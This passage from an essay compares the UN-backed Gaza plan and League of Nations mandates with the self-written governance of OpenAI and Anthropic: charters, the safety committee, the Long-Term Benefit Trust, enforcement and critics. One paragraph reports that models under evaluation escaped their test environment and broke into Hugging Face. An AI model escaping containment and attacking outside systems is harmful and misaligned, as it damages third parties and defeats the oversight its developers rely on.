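Opponents of the Gaza plan are not alone in comparing it to trusteeship. The Center for Israel Education writes that the plan "essentially endorses a trusteeship". In the Security Council, Russia's representative called the plan reminiscent of colonial practices. Francesca Albanese, the UN's independent expert on the Palestinian territories, described it as a "security-first, capital-driven model of foreign control".

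Wilde's general argument fits Gaza better than it fits East Timor, because the resolution delays self-rule until outsiders approve Palestinian institutions. In February 2024, as counsel for the League of Arab States, he had already argued before the International Court of Justice that Israel's occupation had to end immediately and that Palestinian freedom could not depend on an agreement with Israel.

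In its advisory opinion of 19 July 2024, the Court concluded that Israel's continued presence in the occupied Palestinian territory was unlawful and that Israel had to end it as rapidly as possible. It treated the West Bank, East Jerusalem and Gaza as a single territorial unit, and it held that an occupying power cannot attach conditions to the Palestinians' right to self-determination. It said that other states must not recognize the situation as lawful or help maintain it.

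Southey uses each of these findings against the resolution. She argues that the security perimeter allows a presence the Court found unlawful to continue, and that governments that work with the Board may be helping to maintain it. In her view, a separate regime for Gaza risks dividing the single territory, and the conditions on statehood turn a right into a privilege. She adds that self-determination is widely accepted as a peremptory rule, which no ordinary agreement can override and which, on the prevailing view, the Security Council cannot override either.

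The resolution's defenders can also cite the same opinion. The Court left the General Assembly and the Security Council to decide precisely how to end Israel's presence, and the resolution sets out a staged withdrawal. The annexed plan rules out Israeli occupation or annexation of Gaza and provides for the Palestinian Authority's return, which answers part of the objection about dividing the territory. The judges did not examine Israel's conduct in Gaza after the attack of October 2023. The Court's statement about conditions referred to conditions set by an occupying power, whereas the Security Council set the conditions in the resolution.

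The argument about withdrawal is the stronger part of this defence, but the Court asked UN bodies to consider how to end the presence, not whether to let part of it continue without an end date. The distinction between Israel's conditions and the Security Council's is harder to maintain in practice. Under the resolution, the Israeli army must agree to the standards and timetable for its own withdrawal, and Israel has delayed the transition by refusing to admit the committee.

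Sierra Leone put the fragile ceasefire first and voted for the resolution. But its representative told the Security Council that the right to self-determination exists independently of any peace plan, and that the Council could not "extinguish, suspend or condition" it.

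## Companies that say they hold AI for humanity

The Board of Peace claims to govern some two million people for their own good. The American companies OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes its rival Claude, say they develop artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity. No international body gave them this task. Each company wrote its own purpose and gave a separate body, a charity at OpenAI and a trust at Anthropic, some power to hold it to that purpose.

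### OpenAI's duty to humanity

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In its 2018 Charter, which is a statement of principles and not the legal document that creates the corporation, OpenAI declares that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty obliges its holder to put someone else's interests first. OpenAI also promises to minimize conflicts of interest that could interfere with this duty. If a project that shares its values and its concern for safety comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and help it.

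In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm with a cap on investors' returns. In October 2025 it removed the cap and turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) puts Microsoft's stake at about 27 percent and that of employees and other investors at 47 percent, which leaves the Foundation with about 26 percent.

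State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, and those of California and Delaware could have tried to block the change. They let it go ahead in return for 20 commitments, which are listed in *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* quotes the Delaware attorney general as saying the committee can do this even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit release.

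Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested two delays and that nobody had resisted. The campaign found no public details of when or why the committee made these requests.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 AI agents took part. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The rule that only the mission counts is meant for such decisions, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard of the earlier warnings.

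The committee's independence is also limited because nearly all the Foundation's directors sit on the company's board. For some time, Kolter was the only exception. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board and the safety committee. He has only a non-voting observer's seat at the company, which appears to meet the attorneys general's demand for a second director who serves only the Foundation. Christiano had worked at OpenAI and been one of Anthropic's first trustees, so the circle of people who supervise these companies is small, as it was on the Permanent Mandates Commission.

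### Anthropic's trust

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026 and listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one special share that lets it elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company intends the trust to have five independent trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security.

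The trustees have no financial interest in the company, a clear improvement on the governments that ran Nauru. But NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and generally have no vote on other shareholder matters. They would have to work through the directors they elect.

The founders hold another special share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company, so the committee that nominates its directors doesn't have to be independent. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits on that committee.

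In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He also thinks one of the trust's four seats has complications. If he is right, the trust's majority is less secure than it looks, though it would still matter in a dispute that divided the founders or the staff.

### What the law can enforce

| Commitment | Legal force | Who can enforce it |
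|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "fiduciary duty" to humanity | A published principle, which OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general to keep | The attorneys general, if OpenAI abandoned the Charter |
| OpenAI's rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions | Part of the company's legal charter | The attorneys general, and the Foundation by replacing directors |
| The safety committee's power over OpenAI's releases | A contract that OpenAI has not published | The Foundation and the attorneys general |
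| Both companies' duty to balance profit and public benefit | Delaware law | Shareholders with a large enough stake |
| The Anthropic trust's power to elect directors | The rights attached to its share | The trust |

Humanity does not appear in the last column. Under section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. This is close to the English idea of a "trust in the higher sense", which came up in the Banabans' court case.

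Section 367 lets shareholders sue over the balance between profit and public benefit if they own at least 2 percent of the company. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2 percent. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that would be about 24,000 shares. OpenAI is not listed, so its shareholders would need the full 2 percent, worth about $15 billion based on the value of close to $200 billion that Not For Private Gain gives for the Foundation's stake. Latsonas notes that Delaware's courts have not defined what the balance requires, so even a shareholder who qualified would face uncertain law. Shareholders also have a financial reason to oppose a costly delay.

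The attorneys general are the better hope for the public, and Delaware's has said her office is willing to go to court. At OpenAI, they have a charity to supervise and written commitments to enforce. Anthropic was never a charity, so an attorney general would have fewer grounds to act. Its trust is a "purpose trust", which exists to carry out an aim rather than to serve named beneficiaries. Lawyers who helped design it wrote in 2023 that the company and some large, long-standing shareholders could enforce its terms, but they described no such right for the public.

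Outsiders can still sue under ordinary law. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that advocacy groups have sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Such a case depends on harm or unlawful conduct, regardless of what the company has promised humanity.

### Consent, and the meaning of benefit

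The journalist Karen Hao compares AI companies with empires, and others have compared AI with colonial conquest. This report's own comparison, with League mandatories, is narrower because it concerns the promise to use power for someone else's good and the means of checking that promise.

OpenAI's founders in effect appointed themselves. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, under terms that let the trustees elect their successors. Nobody asked humanity to agree, and it is hard to see how anyone could have. The nearest substitute was the review of OpenAI's restructuring by the elected attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose voters make up at most half a percent of the world's population. Many millions of people use the products voluntarily, but a customer who wants help with an essay has not consented to the risks of the next model, and people who never use the products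 may bear those risks too.

The companies also define what counts as a benefit. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, found that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its 2024 tax filing. In *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, he connects the removal with the company's move towards profit. The removal probably has little legal effect, because the Charter still refers to safe AGI and the 2025 commitments include a separate rule on safety. A later change may matter more. According to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, OpenAI's newer principles replace many of its own commitments with suggestions for the whole industry.

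### Evaluators, auditors and secrets

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei urged the AI industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

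Evaluators inside a company could see far more than the Permanent Mandates Commission, which never inspected a territory. Outside investigators have already proved useful. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a report on the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after it happened, much faster than the League responded to the attack on the Bondelzwarts. But METR was explaining an attack that had already happened. Evaluators who find a danger before release will protect the public only if they can publish their findings or someone can act on them. A company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can try to limit both.

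On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as self-regulation. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor who returns every year could become a real check, as the League hoped its annual reports would. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it gives the auditor no power over a company that rejects the findings.

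None of the commitments described here gives the public a right to petition the Foundation or the trust. Not For Private Gain sends its complaints to the attorneys general and asks OpenAI to answer them in the annual report that the 2025 commitments require. It asks when the safety committee intervened, what staff the committee has and how the company informed it of incidents. The Mandates Commission put similar questions to governments, but a campaign cannot summon OpenAI to answer them.

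The companies have a security reason to withhold some of this information. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published. This is partly justified, since details of a model's ability to attack computers could help criminals. But an outsider cannot easily tell whether a secret is necessary or merely convenient, as the UN found at Bikini. Military work makes this harder to judge. OpenAI has a contract with the Pentagon, and Not For Private Gain has asked whether the safety committee reviewed it.

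### Who profits, and what ends the trust

Anthropic's share sale raised $81.3 billion. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 and 245 million shares for each of the seven founders, worth about $20 billion each at the offer price. The founders have pledged to give 80 percent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, is a large shareholder in OpenAI and so receives much of any gain. But because returns are no longer capped, private investors could also receive far more than OpenAI once planned to allow.

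These arrangements have no clear end. Under OpenAI's earlier structure, the nonprofit would have governed AGI once the company had developed it. Not For Private Gain's *November update* lists this among the protections that the restructuring removed. The Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and help it could still end OpenAI's project, but OpenAI would decide whether the rival was safe enough and close enough to success. The Charter suggests a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

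At Anthropic, the founders' special share disappears after most of them have left. Under the filing, the trust could also lose its share. The Standard reports that directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose even if someone with no commitment to that purpose acquired the company.

### What the critics fear

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against the wrong people when they limited shareholders' power to prevent "amoral drift". The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had used that term to describe how market pressure leads public companies to abandon their social commitments. Employees who own shares and the large technology firms that supply computing power also stand to gain from the AI companies' growth, and the companies cannot easily do without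 them. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders".

The chapter's main evidence is from November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman and Microsoft and the staff forced his return within days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not use it without risking the company. The chapter predates OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, but its argument applies equally to Anthropic's trust. Four directors could vote to replace Amodei, and the engineers could then leave with him. A power of removal is worth little if using it would do too much harm, and the League faced a similar problem when Japan kept its islands.

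Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, doubts that any internal arrangement will be enough. In *Confronting AI's Ethical Mirror Test* (2025), he cites tobacco, leaded gasoline and opioids as products whose makers caused great harm when the law did not restrain them. He argues that directors who want to behave well lose their resolve when less scrupulous competitors gain ground and shareholders demand that they keep up, so even a sincere promise may fail. He wants directors to have a duty to workers, consumers and society, and he also wants binding regulation and compensation for people injured by AI.

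Hao goes further in *Empire of AI* (2025), arguing that the companies take data and creative work that does not belong to them, depend on badly paid workers in countries such as Kenya, and control much of the research on their own technology. She writes that they justify this with a civilizing mission, and that each presents itself as the good empire that must defeat a bad one. Hao accepts that they do not use the violence of the old empires. Her comparison is most persuasive about labour and resources, where a promise to benefit all of humanity can hide who bears the burden.

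In *The Silicon Conquistadors*, the legal scholar Francisco Lobo treats AI itself as the possible colonizer. He warns that a system designed to care for people as a mother does might still harm them, as boarding schools harmed Indigenous children in Canada and Australia. Bain makes a similar objection to trusteeship, that good intentions do not justify ruling people without their consent.

### The companies' case

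OpenAI argues that it could not have carried out its mission without large amounts of private money. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) described the restructuring as part of nearly a decade of changes to serve the same mission, and argued that a large shareholding would give the nonprofit more to spend on public benefits. The Foundation said in March 2026 that it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, which is a large sum for a charity but less than 1 percent of the value of its stake. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* claims that the company has the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry.

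OpenAI also says in its Charter that it must be at the forefront of AI to influence how the technology affects society. On this view, a careful developer that stopped would leave the work to less careful ones. Defenders of the mandates similarly argued that the alternative was annexation. Both are good arguments for preferring a restrained power to an unrestrained one, but not for letting either operate without an independent supervisor.

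Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its purpose may lead to decisions that hurt the share price, which gives its directors some protection if they delay a profitable model. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems were safe, regardless of business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept the evaluators on its own but slow down only if the rest of the industry does. The promise and the filing could conflict if a rival were about to overtake Anthropic with a less cautious release.

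### Where the comparison fails

The people who run AI companies belong to the humanity they claim to serve. A British official could neglect Tanganyika and go home, but AI developers could not escape a global catastrophe. This gives the companies a stronger reason to avoid one than any mandatory power had to avoid a famine. This shared risk does less to prevent smaller or unequal harms, since a founder with $20 billion in shares would not suffer from losing a job as a clerk would.

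Courts and legislatures can also bind the companies. Under California's AI safety law, SB 53, OpenAI faces penalties if it breaks the safety framework it published to comply with the law. Not For Private Gain calls that framework weaker than OpenAI's voluntary one, which shows a limit of letting a company write its own rules. But legislators can impose stricter rules without the company's consent, whereas the League needed the mandatory's consent to change a mandate. People in countries without a leading AI developer have much less influence over those laws.

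AI companies do not govern territory, so they cannot tax people, imprison them or take their land by decree. People can also refuse to use a chatbot, though refusing protects them less if employers and governments adopt the technology or if an AI system attacks a hospital's computers. Unlike a mandatory power, which did not own its territory, the companies own their models.

The East India Company, which Burke criticized in a 1783 speech, is in some ways closer to these AI companies than a League mandate is, since it was a corporation with shareholders and a legislature could change its charter. Parliament took India from the Company in 1858, 75 years after Burke's speech and only after a major revolt.
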